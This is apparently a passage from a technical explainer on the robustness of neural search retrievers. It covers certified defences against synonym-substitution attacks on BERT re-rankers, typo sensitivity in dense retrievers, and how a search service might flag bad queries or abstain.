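Suppose the 10th document scores 0.80, the 11th scores 0.40, and every overlap is 90%. If the lower-ranked documents have three replaceable words each, their scores can rise by at most 1 − 0.9³ = 0.27, so none of them can reach the top ten. With five replaceable words the limit is 0.41, which is more than the gap of 0.40, so the top ten can't be certified, although an attack might still fail. If all 58 words of an average passage were replaceable, the overlaps would have to be above 99% to certify the same ranking. This may be one reason the researchers could certify a smaller share of rankings than earlier work could of text classifications.

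Smoothing also makes ordinary results worse. In a test with 200 MS MARCO queries, it reduced a BERT re-ranker's MRR@10 by 18%, from 0.443 to 0.364. Without extra training on altered documents, MRR@10 fell to 0.226. Each score was estimated from 1,000 randomly altered copies of a document, with 95% confidence in the guarantee, so scoring 100 candidates would take 100,000 runs of the model instead of 100.

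The guarantee covers only the listed synonyms. An attacker can still insert a sentence, repeat a keyword or plant a new passage. Wu and colleagues also assume that the query stays the same, so their proof doesn't cover typos in queries.

If a typo moves a dense retriever's query vector by at most r, passage A's lead over passage B can change by at most r times the distance between A and B. In the toy example about Sydney, A's lead was 0.2 and the passages were 1.41 apart, so A is certain to stay ahead if the query moves by less than 0.14. The typo in that example moved it by 0.28, so this bound does not cover it. To use the bound, a developer would need to know how far a typo can move the vector. For single edits, the simplest way to find out is to try them all.

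### Recognising a bad query

A retriever that can't guarantee good results would be more useful if it could flag bad ones. Nearest-neighbour search doesn't do this by itself, because some passages are always closest to the query vector, even if the query is a string of random letters. BM25 at least gives every passage a score of 0 when none of the query's words occurs in the collection, so the service can display a "no results" message.

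Contrastive training doesn't give scores a fixed meaning, which makes it difficult to solve this by returning nothing when the best score is below some threshold. The loss depends only on each passage's softmax share, and scores of 4, 2 and 1 give the same shares as 7, 5 and 4. Training therefore teaches the model to order the passages for one query, but the loss doesn't require a score of 4 to mean the same thing for two different queries.

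Even unrelated texts can also have a high similarity when their vectors are crowded together. Meaningless inputs can score well too, as images made from noise did in CLIP.

Comparing the top result with the others avoids the problem of a fixed threshold, but the top result can be wrong even when its lead is large. In the worked example of the contrastive loss, the typo gave the wrong passage 67% of the total, which made the wrong result look fairly certain. If a typo produces another real word, such as "apply" for "apple", the retriever may even find passages that match the mistyped query very well.

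A service could also rerun the query with a few likely corrections to see whether the results change, or check whether BM25 and the dense retriever return similar passages. Differences would be a reason for caution, though the two retrievers often return different passages for good queries too.

The usual benchmarks give developers little reason to work on such warnings. Thakur et al. and Li et al. both used nDCG@10, on which a retriever scores 0 whether it returns ten useless passages or reports that it found nothing.

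Whether a warning helps depends on what the service does with it. Suppose a retriever fails on 100 of 1,000 queries, and a warning signal flags 60 of these failures along with 5% of the 900 successful queries, for a total of 105 flags, 45 of them wrong. If the service refuses to answer flagged queries, it withholds 60 bad results and 45 good ones. If it shows the results with a suggestion such as "Did you mean sydney climate?", a false alarm does the user almost no harm.

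Automatic correction is riskier than asking the user, who may not notice the change. When a language model writes the answer, a false alarm that makes it abstain leaves the user with no answer, while a missed warning may produce a confident answer based on the wrong passages. The best threshold therefore depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be. Developers have to set it using a sample of queries, so they need to test it on kinds of query not in that sample.
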